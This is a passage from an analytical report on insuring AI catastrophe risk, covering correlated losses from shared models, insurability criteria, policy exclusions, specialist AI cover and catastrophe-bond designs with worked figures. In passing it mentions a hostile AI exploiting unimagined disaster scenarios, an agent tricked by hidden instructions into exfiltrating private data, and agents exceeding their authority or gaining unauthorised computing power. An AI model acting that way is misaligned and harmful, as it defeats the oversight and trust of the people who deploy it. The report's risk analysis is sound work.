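Keeping the writers and the underwriters apart is useful because a vivid story can make a disaster seem likely, and underwriters who did not write it may find it easier to call it nearly impossible. Stories can also help people find ways to prevent a disaster. For example, if a terrorist in one story needs both a model's advice and access to a laboratory, restricting either could stop the attack.

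Adding detail to a scenario makes the loss easier to estimate but the scenario less probable. The chance of a bomb at one particular corner at 11 o'clock on a given Tuesday is practically zero. To get a useful total, underwriters have to estimate the probabilities of whole classes of events, such as radioactive bombs in large cities, and make sure the classes do not overlap.

Carpenter and colleagues prove that an analyst who overlooks imagined disasters will underestimate the expected loss. However, they measure the shortfall against their own method's estimate, and in their model of measurement error they assume that mistakes about losses average to zero. If underwriters always guessed ten times too high, adding more imagined disasters could make the total less accurate. They admit there is "no reality check" on an imagined loss until a catastrophe happens.

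Their model also assumes that the average loss is finite, which may be false if AI losses resemble the cyber losses with a tail index below 1. It treats disasters as independent, although one newly discovered flaw could lead to a series of attacks. And it leaves out disasters nobody has imagined. Carpenter and colleagues warn that a hostile AI system could choose one of these, so they suggest keeping some of the stories secret.

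Without a loss history, scenario methods can produce fairly concrete estimates of how much damage a described disaster would do, but the probabilities remain expert guesses. Those guesses may still be good enough for a decision. If the limit is 1 in a million and experts' estimates range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, they disagree by a factor of 100 but agree that the risk is too high. If their estimates range from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1,000, they cannot say whether the risk meets the limit.

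The MIRI essay cites a 2023 survey in which the median expert estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. These are opinions about the whole field of AI, not measurements of one project's risk in one year. But an estimate 1,000 times lower would still be well above Compton's limit of 3 in a million.

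## Why insurers struggle to cover extreme AI losses

A company that accepts a small risk of a very large loss can try to insure against it. Insurers can often cover such risks cheaply by pooling them, collecting premiums from many customers and paying the few who have losses. Pooling works badly when a single event causes losses for many customers at once, and companies that use AI mostly depend on a few models.

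### Pooling and shared failures

Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss. It should expect 100 claims a year, costing $100 million. If the losses are independent, the number of claims has a standard deviation of about 10, so the total stays below about $126 million in 199 years out of 200. To survive a 1-in-200 year, the insurer needs about $26 million on top of the expected claims.

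Now suppose all 10,000 customers use the same AI model, and their losses come only from a fault in that model, which has a 1% chance of occurring each year. Each customer faces the same risk as before, and claims still average $100 million a year. But the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other one.

Customers pay for the extra capital this requires. The table assumes investors want 8% a year for putting their money at risk. The middle column splits the customers equally among three models, each with an independent 1% chance of a fault.

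| | Independent losses | Three shared models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Claims in a 1-in-200 year | $126 million | $3.3 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected claims per policy | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Cost of capital per policy | about $200 | about $26,000 | about $79,000 |

Few companies would pay almost $90,000 a year to remove a 1% chance of losing $1 million.

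Selling more policies reduces the capital needed per policy only if the losses are independent. With 20,000 independent policies, the capital needed per policy falls from about $2,600 to $1,800, but with one shared model it stays at $990,000. Even a correlation of 0.01 between losses means that 10,000 policies spread risk no better than 99 independent ones, by the formula used earlier for AI forecasters.

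A rarer shared fault can fall outside Solvency II's 1-in-200 standard, as System B's disaster does. If each customer has a 0.9% chance of a loss of its own, and the shared fault has a 0.1% chance of occurring, claims in a 1-in-200 year would be about $115 million, which is less than in the independent case, but once in 1,000 years they would reach $10 billion.

Heavy tails can also make total losses grow faster than premiums, even when losses are independent. If losses have a tail index of 2/3, close to the estimates for cyber losses, doubling the number of policies multiplies the typical total loss by about 2.8 but only doubles the premiums. An insurer can avoid this by capping what each policy pays, but the customer then bears any loss above the cap.

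### Dependence on a few model providers

Three providers account for more than 80% of business deployments of AI models, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers cannot afford a provider's mistake that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". The Washington think tank CSIS quotes him in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026).

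Insurers already cover hurricanes, which also damage many properties at once. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, point out that a hurricane is an outside event with a measurable strength. An AI failure might instead come from a provider's update that makes a model worse at certain requests, with no obvious start and no agreed scale of severity. A property insurer can also limit its losses by no longer selling policies along one stretch of coast. To limit AI losses in the same way, an insurer would need to know which models its customers use, including those built into other companies' software, and it usually doesn't.

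A shared fault may not harm every customer, because some companies would use the model for unaffected tasks and others would catch the error before it did damage. If a fault harmed only a tenth of the 10,000 customers, the claims would come to $1 billion, still about eight times the total for a 1-in-200 year with independent losses.

### Berliner's nine criteria

In 1982, Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out nine criteria for judging whether private insurers can cover a risk. The Geneva Association (2025), an insurance industry think tank, applied them to generative AI, systems that produce text, images or other content. An asterisk marks the three criteria that the association thinks generative AI fails.

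| Criterion | Main concern about generative AI |
|---|---|
| Random losses | Hard to tell whether failures are random without systematic testing |
| Maximum possible loss* | Faulty code could disrupt many services at once |
| Average loss* | Financial and reputational damage could be high |
| Loss frequency | Little data now, though there should be enough in a few years |
| Information asymmetry* | Insurers struggle to check how customers manage AI |
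| Adequate premiums | Uncertainty raises prices, which small firms may be unable to pay |
| Acceptable limits | Insurers hesitate to offer large amounts of cover |
| Public policy | Some uses produce harmful or biased content |
| Legality | Copyright, liability and AI laws are still changing |

CSIS reports the Geneva Association's ratings inconsistently. In one place, it says generative AI fails three criteria, is under strain on five and satisfies one. In another, it says AI fails three and is at risk on the other six, and it lists loss frequency instead of average loss among the failures. The Geneva Association's own summary lists the failures as maximum loss, average loss and information asymmetry, so CSIS's second list is wrong about loss frequency. The association calls its ratings subjective.

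Leung and colleagues use six criteria for insurability, a shorter version of Berliner's list that adds independence of losses as a separate criterion. They judge that hallucination, in which a model presents something false as fact, meets all six. The failure of a widely shared model does not meet three of them, because the losses are not independent, they have no clear maximum, and no price would suit both insurer and customer.

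### Short records and unstable averages

Insurers normally set premiums from past losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, task length would grow eightfold during a one-year policy, so last year's claims would come from much less capable agents.

Counts of public incidents are a poor substitute for data on losses. Martin Eling of the University of St. Gallen compared four databases of AI incidents and lawsuits in *Understanding AI risk* (2026). According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*, he estimated growth of between 29.7% and 62.2% a year, depending on the database. At those rates, incidents double every 1.4 to 2.7 years. Eling warns that the figures also reflect wider use of AI and changes in reporting, so insurers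 should not treat them as estimates of losses.

The size of a typical loss is also unclear. CSIS's examples range from 812 Canadian dollars for a refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented, to a $25 million deepfake fraud at the engineering firm Arup, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The average of these three is about $500 million, nearly all of it from the settlement. The three are also different kinds of events that an insurer would probably cover under different policies.

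### Hidden information and moral hazard

Suppose half of an insurer's customers are careful firms with a 0.5% chance of a $1 million loss, and the other half are careless firms with a 1.5% chance. An insurer that cannot tell them apart has to charge everyone at least $10,000. The careful firms, whose expected loss is only $5,000, may go without insurance. If they do, the insurer has to charge the remaining firms at least $15,000, a problem economists call adverse selection.

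Survey evidence suggests that AI insurance could appeal most to the firms most likely to make claims. The Geneva Association surveyed 600 people who make insurance decisions for companies in six countries. It found that demand for AI cover was higher among firms that used AI more often or had already suffered a severe AI failure.

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. For example, an insured company might let an AI agent make payments without human approval. Insurers can discourage this by making customers bear part of each loss, or by requiring safeguards and checking that customers use them.

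Insurers currently find it difficult to check how well customers manage AI risk. In 2025 the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriters at Lloyd's of London, surveyed 144 market participants about AI. CSIS quotes its conclusion that most answers relied on "views and opinions rather than data", partly because insurers rarely ask how customers use AI. The insurance blueprint reports that nearly half of surveyed Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey by the consultancy Deloitte, only one business in five said it had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The two surveys covered different companies, so the underwriters may have had safer customers than average, but the gap between the two figures is large.

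### Silent cover

Most of the AI risk that insurers already bear comes from older policies that neither mention nor exclude AI, which is known as silent cover. A general liability policy might pay when a customer follows a chatbot's bad advice and gets hurt, even though the insurer didn't consider chatbots when it set the premium.

The blueprint puts the silent share of insurers' exposure to AI agents at over 90% as of March 2026. Aon gives the same figure for insured AI risks in general, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. Three Aon employees co-wrote the blueprint, so the two figures may not be independent.

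Silent cover may not pay when a company needs it. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a report that forecasts disputes over AI claims under such policies. One dispute could be over the definition of "user". According to CSIS, a review after the Hugging Face incident, with input from about 700 corporate security chiefs, advised companies to check how their policies define the word. If a "user" must be an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover damage by an agent acting on its own. Yet more than 60% of the medium and large firms in the Geneva Association's survey believed that their existing insurance covered generative AI.

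### Exclusions

Optional exclusions for generative AI took effect on January 1, 2026, in the standard policy wording that the data company Verisk publishes for US insurers. One of the new forms, CG 40 47, removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. The National Law Review explains that an insurer may be able to invoke that phrase even if AI was only one of several causes.

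The insurer W. R. Berkley has introduced a broader "absolute" exclusion for some specialist policies. CSIS says it applies to any "actual or alleged use" of AI, so the insurer could refuse a claim just because the person suing the policyholder alleged that AI was involved.

By April 2026 state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI losses, according to a report in The Information that CSIS cites. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found 2,369 generative-AI exclusions filed for general liability policies in 49 states by mid-2026.

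These filings let insurers exclude AI but do not show how many policies do so. The insurer AIG says it adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically but has no current plans to use the exclusion. Bloomberg Law says the rollout has been limited so far and that policyholders should worry more about older exclusions, such as those for cyber incidents or professional services, which insurers can also apply to AI claims. AI exclusions could still spread as companies renew their policies, and Verisk is considering new ones for AI agents.

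Marsh, the largest insurance broker, opposes broad AI exclusions. In October 2026 its chief executive, John Doyle, said they could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). The head of its brokerage business wrote to insurers that Marsh would advise clients to seek cover elsewhere if an insurer imposed AI exclusions. Marsh represents the companies that buy insurance, so it has a commercial interest in broad cover. Insurers have a strong reason to resist this, because silent cover could expose them to thousands of simultaneous claims for which they never collected a premium.

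### The cover that companies can buy

A few insurers sell policies written specifically for AI. The table compares the policies' reported limits, and OpenAI's reported cover, with the $100 billion disaster in the earlier System B example.

| Cover | Reported limit | Share of a $100 billion loss |
|---|---|---|
| Armilla, a specialist AI insurer | up to $25 million | 0.025% |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | up to $50 million | 0.05% |
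| Munich Re's policy for AI model errors | up to $50 million | 0.05% |
| OpenAI's cover for emerging AI risks | up to $300 million | 0.3% |

The Financial Times reported OpenAI's figure in October 2025, citing people familiar with the policy, and the company may have more cover now. Anthropic's copyright settlement alone was five times that figure. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover if they could, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

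OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up captives, which are subsidiaries that insure their parent company. A captive can set aside money for a bad year, but the parent still bears the loss unless the captive buys cover from an outside insurer.

Specialist policies also contain gaps. Some cover only a named model used for a stated purpose, according to Bloomberg Law, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain. Anthropic says developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior", so a black-box exclusion could rule out many of the systems that companies want to insure. In 2024, the insurer AXA XL introduced an add-on for companies that build or deploy their own generative models, but it does not cover those that only use a service such as ChatGPT.

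Insurers are offering more AI coverage, mostly for smaller risks. The cyber insurer Cowbell plans to sell a policy for small and medium-sized US firms from January 1, 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. The policy will cover cases in which an agent exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval or runs up large usage charges.

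### Which threats insurers say they cover

Leung and colleagues compared 55 threats from AI with 26 insurance products, older policy types and exclusions. They recorded the position of each of the 26 on each threat, which gave 1,430 combinations.

| Public position | Combinations | Share of those with a position |
|---|---|---|
| Covers the threat | 243 | 52.7% |
| Silent or unclear | 127 | 27.5% |
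| Excludes the threat | 91 | 19.7% |
| No position found | 969 | |

These results come from public statements, not paid claims. If an insurer's website named hallucination, the researchers counted it as covered, even though the contract might cover less. They therefore treat 52.7% as an upper limit. They may also have undercounted exclusions, because they recorded Verisk's wording as excluding only three threats and accept that a court could read it much more broadly. The table also leaves out the amount of cover. AIUC's policy counts as covering 44 of the 55 threats, all within its $50 million limit.

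Several insurers cover hallucination, copyright infringement, leaks of sensitive data and gradual loss of accuracy. No product explicitly covers employees' unauthorised use of AI tools. Companies' false claims about their own AI are also hard to insure, because liability policies have long excluded deliberate deception.

Another hard case is an agent that can read private data, receive untrusted messages and communicate with the outside world. An attacker can make the agent send the data out by hiding instructions in a message. Leung and colleagues think companies should remove one of these three abilities before looking for insurance. They think the only new kind of insurance problem is the failure of a shared model. None of the products they studied covers the combined losses such a failure could cause across many insurers.

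Insurers' coverage also does not closely match the recorded incidents. A companion paper compared the same threats with 3,054 public incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products covered gradual loss of accuracy, which caused none of the recorded incidents, while only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. This does not prove that insurers have chosen badly, because gradual errors may attract less publicity than fraud.

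Eling draws a similar line between insurable and uninsurable losses. In his view, insurers can manage operational errors with clear causes and limited costs, as well as some liability claims and cyberattacks that use AI. It is much harder to insure failures that affect many organisations at once, losses with no clear responsible party, and extreme scenarios with little history.

### The case for cover in the billions by 2030

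*Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that by 2030 individual companies could buy cover in the billions through a "tower" of policies, in which one insurer pays the first part of a loss, another the next, and so on. Insurers would test a customer's AI system before selling a policy and keep testing it afterwards. They would base the price on test results, safeguards and the amount of use rather than wait for a long record of claims.

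Munich Re already does something like this. Under a policy it has sold since 2018, it and the customer agree on a target error rate, and Munich Re pays if the system does worse. Tests can also reveal differences between customers. In an example from the blueprint, researchers tried to extract copyrighted texts from models of similar ability and got very different results, apparently because the developers used different safeguards. An insurer that could measure such differences could charge careful customers less and reduce adverse selection.

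The blueprint adds that insurers priced nuclear accidents accurately in the 1970s with very little loss data. It also estimates that developing an AI system and learning from its use takes about eight months, compared with ten years for cars, so insurers could learn quickly.

Insurers can use testing to price common errors much more reliably than rare disasters. Suppose an agent performs 1 million tasks a year, and its owner wants insurance against a $50 million loss. If the agent completes 1 million tests without such a loss, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 losses per million tasks, or $150 million in expected losses a year. Lowering that bound to $150,000 a year would take a billion tests without a loss. An insurer that charges $150,000 after fewer tests is relying mostly on its own judgement about the system.

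Insurers would also have to share incident data and agree on safety standards, although each can gain an advantage by keeping its data private. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature. CSIS cites a 2025 study in which Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and did little to improve their customers' security. If AI insurers did the same, cover could expand without making disasters less likely.

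Several of the blueprint's authors have a financial interest in its success. The lead author, Cristian Trout, works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance. Others work for the insurers QBE and Generali or the brokers Aon and Tysers. The authors also include academics and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. The blueprint says that Trout's co-authors do not necessarily endorse every claim. Insurers would profit from a larger market, but they would lose heavily if they sold billions of dollars of cover too cheaply, so their participation is some evidence that they take the idea seriously.

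The forecast mostly leaves out losses from shared models. The blueprint advises insurers to exclude failures of upstream model providers for now, because insurers cannot yet cover the accumulated losses. Without that exclusion, selling $2 billion towers to 1,000 companies that use the same model could expose insurers to $2 trillion of claims. But the exclusion means a company could have billions of dollars of cover for mistakes in how it set up its own agent and none for a fault in the underlying model. After a failure, the insurer and the company would need detailed records to work out whether the setup or the model caused the loss.

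### A $100 billion disaster

According to the blueprint, private insurers will probably offer limited cover for AI disasters that cost less than about $50 billion, and almost none for larger ones. In its scenario, a disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage could reduce US economic output by several trillion dollars over five years, as insurers suddenly withdraw AI cover, companies stop adopting AI, regulators react harshly and investors pull out.

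The precedent for the AI scenario is the aftermath of the September 11, 2001 terrorist attacks, when insurers withdrew terrorism cover, which halted major construction projects and grounded airlines until governments intervened. The blueprint gives no probability for the AI scenario, and the economic damage would depend on how many companies stopped using AI without insurance. Some would probably continue, since companies have adopted AI quickly with very little explicit cover. Others may have adopted it only because they believed their existing policies would pay.

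The blueprint also estimates that good insurance could make annual US output about $200 billion higher in ten years by encouraging companies to use AI. To get this figure, AIUC took an International Monetary Fund forecast and raised the US score for AI readiness from 0.71 to 0.79, on a scale with a maximum of 1. The size of that increase is AIUC's assumption about what insurance could do.

For losses above $50 billion, the blueprint looks to catastrophe bonds, a mutual insurer owned by AI developers, and government backstops.

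## Catastrophe bonds and the missing market for AI disaster risk

Catastrophe bonds let insurers pass extreme losses to investors, who put up money in advance and lose some or all of it if a defined disaster happens. Insurers developed them in the 1990s, after Hurricane Andrew and the Northridge earthquake strained the usual sources of cover. The market reached $65.6 billion at the end of June 2026, according to the trade publication Artemis (2026).

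### How the money moves

In late 2025 the insurer Beazley sponsored a $300 million bond to cover losses on its cyber policies. The money in such a bond moves in five steps:

1. The sponsor buys reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, from a special-purpose company that exists only for this deal.
2. The company sells bonds to investors and puts the proceeds in a trust account, usually in safe short-term assets. This money is the collateral.
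3. The sponsor pays a regular premium. The company passes it on to the investors as a coupon, along with the interest that the collateral earns.
4. If the trigger condition occurs, the company pays the sponsor out of the collateral, and the investors lose that amount.
5. If it does not occur, the investors get their money back when the bond matures, typically after two to five years.

Beazley's bond had three classes with different levels of risk. Artemis reports coupons of 7% on $140 million, 9% on $100 million and 10.5% on $60 million. Beazley therefore pays about $25 million a year for $300 million of cover.

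The trigger also determines how much the investors lose. Beazley's first cyber bond, in January 2023, covered losses above $300 million from a single event, up to a maximum of $45 million, according to the law firm Locke Lord (2023). If L is Beazley's loss in millions of dollars, then

payout = min(45, max(L − 300, 0))

A $320 million loss would cost investors $20 million, and any loss of $345 million or more would cost them the full $45 million.

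The collateral is already in the account, so the sponsor need not worry that investors will be unable to pay. But every dollar of cover needs a dollar of collateral. Brad Adderley of the law firm Appleby points out in Mondaq's *Commingling Of Risks* that reinsurers can take on more risk than bond investors with the same capital. Suppose ten $500 million bonds each have a 2% chance a year of paying out in full, independently of the others. They need $5 billion of collateral. A reinsurer selling the same cover would need only $1 billion to survive all but the worst 1 year in 200, because three or more payouts in one year would be very unlikely. If one faulty AI model could trigger all ten, the reinsurer would need $5 billion too. Full collateral is therefore less of a disadvantage for shared AI failures than for hurricanes.

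### What investors charge

Investors start from the expected loss, the share of their money they would lose in an average year. The multiple is the coupon, excluding interest on the collateral, divided by the expected loss. Property catastrophe bonds had an average multiple of 2.97 in 2025, according to figures from the rating agency AM Best in Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced*. At that multiple, a bond with an expected loss of 2% would pay a coupon of about 6%.

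Investors charge more for risks they find hard to model. *Catalysing Cyber Risk Transfer to Capital Markets* (Pain, 2024), a Geneva Association report, puts the average multiple for the first cyber bonds at over 8. The multiple for meteorite impacts and volcanic eruptions, which are also hard to model, was about 4.

Multiples on cyber catastrophe bonds have since fallen, from between 10.5 and 11.3 on Beazley's 2024 bonds to between 5.1 and 8.5 on its $300 million bond. AM Best thinks this may be due less to investors becoming familiar with cyber risk than to sponsors explaining their policies and models to them.

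### Cyber bonds as a precedent

Cyber bonds are the closest existing model for AI bonds because software faults, like AI failures, can affect many companies at once. The table shows some of the main deals.

| Date | Sponsor | Size | Losses or event that trigger a payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Beazley | $45 million | Beazley's losses from one event |
| December 2023 | Swiss Re | $50 million | Losses across the insurance industry from one event |
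| April 2024 | Hannover Re | $13.75 million | Length of an outage at a major US cloud provider |
| Late 2025 | Beazley | $300 million | Beazley's losses from one event |
| Late 2025 | Chubb | $150 million | Chubb's total losses over a year |

Outstanding cyber bonds that large institutions can trade grew from $785 million at the end of 2024 to $1.235 billion at the end of 2025. In November 2026, Beazley was seeking at least another $200 million, according to *Beazley returns with $200m target for fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond* (Evans, 2026).

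Cyber catastrophe bonds have grown fast from a small base, but they still make up only about 2% of the catastrophe bond market and depend on a few repeat sponsors. Artemis reports that the rating agency S&P found that no new sponsor joined in 2025 and that two earlier ones, Axis Capital and Swiss Re, looked unlikely to renew.

No AI catastrophe bond appears to have reached the market by December 2026. Singh's *Why insurers are turning to hedge funds* reports that insurers have considered bonds of up to $1 billion for AI data centres, mainly against earthquakes and hurricanes. These would cover damage to buildings and chips, but not harm caused by the models running on them. In September, Newmoney's *Ομόλογα καταστροφών* reported that even bonds dedicated to data centres lacked suitable pricing models and standard structures. Adderley said in October that sponsors were mostly combining cyber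 with property cover instead of introducing new kinds of risk.

Investors in cyber bonds may already bear some AI risk. If an AI agent spread malware and Beazley's policies covered the damage, those claims would count towards the trigger. Losses from a faulty model's bad credit decisions probably would not count, because nobody would have broken into a system. According to Homeland Security Newswire's summary of Eling's study, this is an important difference between AI and cyber risk, and capital-market tools could become a useful addition to specialised AI insurance.

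### The AI Frontiers proposal

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that AI developers sponsor catastrophe bonds directly, without an insurer. It calculates the coupon as

coupon = expected loss + risk multiple × expected loss

With an expected loss of 2% and a risk multiple of 4 to 6, the coupon is 10% to 14%. If five developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, each paid $10 million a year, their $50 million would support

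$50 million / 0.14 ≈ $357 million of cover, or

$50 million / 0.10 = $500 million of cover

This would pay at most 0.5% of a $100 billion loss. It would still be a useful addition for smaller disasters, since OpenAI's reported cover for emerging AI risks was only $300 million in 2025.

All three inputs are assumptions. The proposal assumes 2% without any record of AI disasters to measure it from, and the result depends heavily on that figure. If the covered disaster had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year, like System B's, the same formula would give a coupon of 0.5% to 0.7%, and $50 million would support $7 billion to $10 billion in bonds. Investors would probably refuse to take on an unfamiliar risk for so little.

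The formula also adds the expected loss on top of the multiple, while the multiples usually quoted for cyber bonds are the coupon divided by the expected loss, so they already include it. Calculated that way, a coupon of 10% to 14% is a multiple of 5 to 7, which is within the range for Beazley's latest bond. A multiple of 4 to 6 would instead give a coupon of 8% to 12% and up to $625 million of cover.

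The $500 million figure is for all five developers together. If they shared one pool, a disaster at one company could use up the cover that the other four had helped pay for. If each had its own bond, none would have more than $100 million. Catastrophe bonds also usually pay out only once, so after a disaster the developers would have to raise new money from investors who had just lost money.

AI Frontiers suggests that the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years if regulators made cover mandatory and investors gained confidence. At the proposed coupons, developers would pay $300 million to $700 million a year to cover 3% to 5% of a $100 billion loss. Full cover would cost them at least $10 billion a year. It would also require more collateral than the whole catastrophe bond market held in mid-2026, equal to about three quarters of the record $136 billion in all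 insurance-linked investments in 2025. The Business Times' *Hedge fund money is reshaping a 180-year-old insurance model* attributes the $136 billion figure to the broker Aon.

### A surcharge for unsafe developers

The proposal is also meant to prevent disasters. Independent assessors would score each developer's safety practices in a "Catastrophic Risk Index", and the developer would pay a base coupon plus a surcharge that depended on its score. Property insurance offers a partial precedent. According to GARP (2025), an association of risk managers, North Carolina's property insurance association raised $600 million in 2025 with the first catastrophe bond to reward work done before a storm to reduce damage. Several earlier attempts at such a bond had failed.

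The surcharge would be a weak incentive at the proposed size. A developer paying $10 million a year could avoid paying another $10 million by scoring well enough to escape a doubled coupon. AI Frontiers says that leading developers already spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on safety research and compliance, so the saving would be a few percent of that at most. The incentive would be much stronger if developers had to buy billions of dollars of cover. It would then matter more that the index measured actual safety, since companies would work hard to improve their scores.

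### AI risk bonds and their yield

A second design, the AI risk bond, also puts investors' money in escrow, but pays it directly to victims. Each developer chooses the event that triggers a payout and describes it before selling the bond. Independent auditors then rate the developer's risk management and the trigger, and investors use the ratings to decide what return they require.

The model behind this design compares a safe asset, which turns $1 into r, with a bond that turns $1 into R unless the trigger occurs. If it does occur, the investor loses everything. Let π be the probability of the trigger and a the investor's aversion to risk. The value the investor places on wealth w is 1 − e^(−aw), so each extra dollar is worth less than the one before. An investor is indifferent between the two assets when

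1 − e^(−ar) = (1 − π)(1 − e^(−aR))

The left side is the value of the safe asset. The right side is the probability that the bond survives multiplied by its value if it does. Solving for the bond's extra return gives

R − r = (1/a) × ln[(1 − π) / (1 − πe^(ar))]

The table compares this formula with AI Frontiers' rule, using a risk multiple of 5, a safe return of 4% (r = 1.04) and a = 2.5. These values are chosen so that the two roughly agree at a 2% risk.

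| Yearly chance that investors lose everything | Coupon under AI Frontiers' rule | Extra return under the risk-bond formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 5.4% |
| 2% | 12% | 11.7% |
| 4% | 24% | 29.3% |
| 8% | 48% | No return is high enough |

This investor would not buy a bond with a risk above 7.4% at any return, because extra wealth eventually adds almost nothing to the value of a success. The cutoff depends partly on the assumption that the investor puts everything into a single bond. A fund that put 1% of its money into one would tolerate more risk.

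In the model, the impact of an AI system, Z, is positive when it does good and negative when it does harm. The bond pays out if Z falls to a threshold τ or below. Z follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a mean of μ and a spread set by s, so

π = 1 / (1 + e^((μ − τ)/s))

A developer can lower its borrowing cost by making its system better on average, which raises the mean, μ. If μ is above the threshold, the developer can also lower the cost by disclosing more about the system, which makes investors less uncertain and lowers s.

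Disclosure helps much more when the tail is thin, as it is in the logistic distribution. If the probability of disaster, π, is 2%, halving s reduces it to 0.04%. With a Pareto tail and an index of 1.1, halving the scale of losses would reduce π only to about 0.9%. Investors who feared a heavy tail would therefore value a developer's disclosure much less.

Letting developers write their own triggers creates another problem, because the design relies on investors to demand a higher return when a trigger is too narrow. A narrow trigger makes a payout less likely, so the formula gives a lower return. A developer could therefore get a cheap bond by covering only a disaster that almost nobody expects. Investors might demand more for a vague trigger, since they could lose money unexpectedly, but they have no financial reason to demand more for a precise one that leaves most victims without compensation.

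### One disaster under three triggers

AI Frontiers considers three kinds of trigger: damages awarded by courts, an event that instruments can measure, and total losses across the industry. They differ mainly in speed, the incentives they give developers, and basis risk, which is the chance that a bond pays when there is no loss or fails to pay when there is one.

Suppose a developer's update makes AI agents at thousands of firms send payments to the wrong accounts for three days. The firms lose $20 billion, and courts eventually order the developer to pay $3 billion. The developer has sponsored a $500 million bond. The table shows what might happen under three versions of the bond's terms.

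| Trigger | Result | Possible time to payout |
|---|---|---|
| Courts award more than $1 billion against the developer | Pays $500 million | Five years |
| The developer's service goes down for more than 12 hours | Pays nothing, because the model stayed online | None |
| AI losses across the industry exceed $10 billion in a year | Pays $500 million | One year |

Using a court award as the bond's trigger matches the developer's legal costs most closely and keeps the cost of unsafe behaviour tied to the company responsible. But most cyber bonds have lasted three years or less, so a court case could easily outlast the bond. The collateral would have to stay locked up until the case ended, and investors would want more money for the wait. The terms would also have to specify whether an out-of-court settlement counts.

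A bond triggered by a measured event can pay out within weeks. Hannover Re's cloud bond can use such a trigger because anyone can tell when a major cloud service is down. But this trigger would cover none of the loss in the payment disaster, and it could pay $500 million for a 13-hour holiday outage that hardly harmed anyone. A broader trigger, such as an AI gaining unauthorised access to a certain amount of computing power, would often depend on the developer's own logs. Earthquake bonds don't have this weakness because the sponsor does not operate all the seismographs.

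An industry-loss trigger avoids arguments about which company caused the losses. But the developer would collect $500 million even if a rival's model had caused the whole disaster, and its own good behaviour would do little to prevent a payout. The definition of loss also matters. If AI exclusions spread, a $20 billion disaster might produce only $2 billion of insured losses, and an index that counted only those would fall far short of the $10 billion threshold.

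Basis risk also makes cover more expensive. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance each year, and a measured trigger catches 70% of disasters but also fires in 0.5% of years without one. The chance of a payout is then

0.7 × 1% + 0.5% × 99% ≈ 1.2%

About 41% of payouts would come in years without a disaster. If investors charged five times the expected loss, the coupon would be about 6%, which is 8.5 times the 0.7% chance that the bond pays when the sponsor needs it.

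AI Frontiers suggests combining triggers. A measured failure could move the collateral into escrow, and a court decision would release it. This would secure the money quickly, but victims would still have to wait for the court, and the bond would still not cover disasters the instruments did not detect.

### What a liquid market would need

In a liquid market, people can buy and sell quickly without moving the price much. Liquidity would let investors who became worried about AI sell their bonds before they matured, and it would produce a regularly updated price for AI disaster risk. Even cyber bonds have little liquidity, and a market for AI bonds lacks several necessary parts.

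A standard contract would help traders, who cannot easily compare bonds that define a disaster in different ways. Pain found that varied wording in cyber policies was a major deterrent to investors. After a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million computers in July 2024, some investors in cyber bonds were reportedly surprised to learn that the bonds could cover an accident. Comparison could be even harder for AI risk bonds, because every developer would write its own trigger.

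**Agreed loss data and models.** Buyers of Beazley's larger cyber bonds could compare results from two specialist modelling firms. Moneycab's *Beazley, Gallagher Re und Munich Re erweitern Modell zur Bewertung von Cyberrisiken* reports that Beazley, Munich Re and the broker Gallagher Re have extended a shared model of malware losses, which is free for the industry to use, to include losses that spread through supply chains. An AI version would need data on which companies use which AI models, which insurers mostly lack, and estimates of what would happen if each AI model failed.

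Developers, and insurers whose older policies cover AI by accident, have an obvious reason to buy protection. The likely sellers are specialist funds that already hold catastrophe bonds. A fund dedicated to cyber risk would be a plausible place to start, and Beazley has helped set up a platform for such funds in Bermuda (Evans, 2026, *Beazley partnered with Integral ILS on new cyber ILS fund platform*). But many funds need their own investors' permission before they can take on a new kind of risk. Only about 10 to 15 investors bought the first cyber bonds, compared with as many as 40 for a natural-disaster bond.

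A bank that sells an option on a share can offset its risk by buying some of the shares, but a bank that sold protection against an AI disaster would have nothing similar to buy. It could pay a reinsurer to take the risk, but ten reinsurers reportedly provide over 80% of cyber reinsurance, and they may already have as much of this kind of risk as they want. Without a good way to offset their risk, dealers would keep their positions small and set a wide gap between their buying and selling prices.

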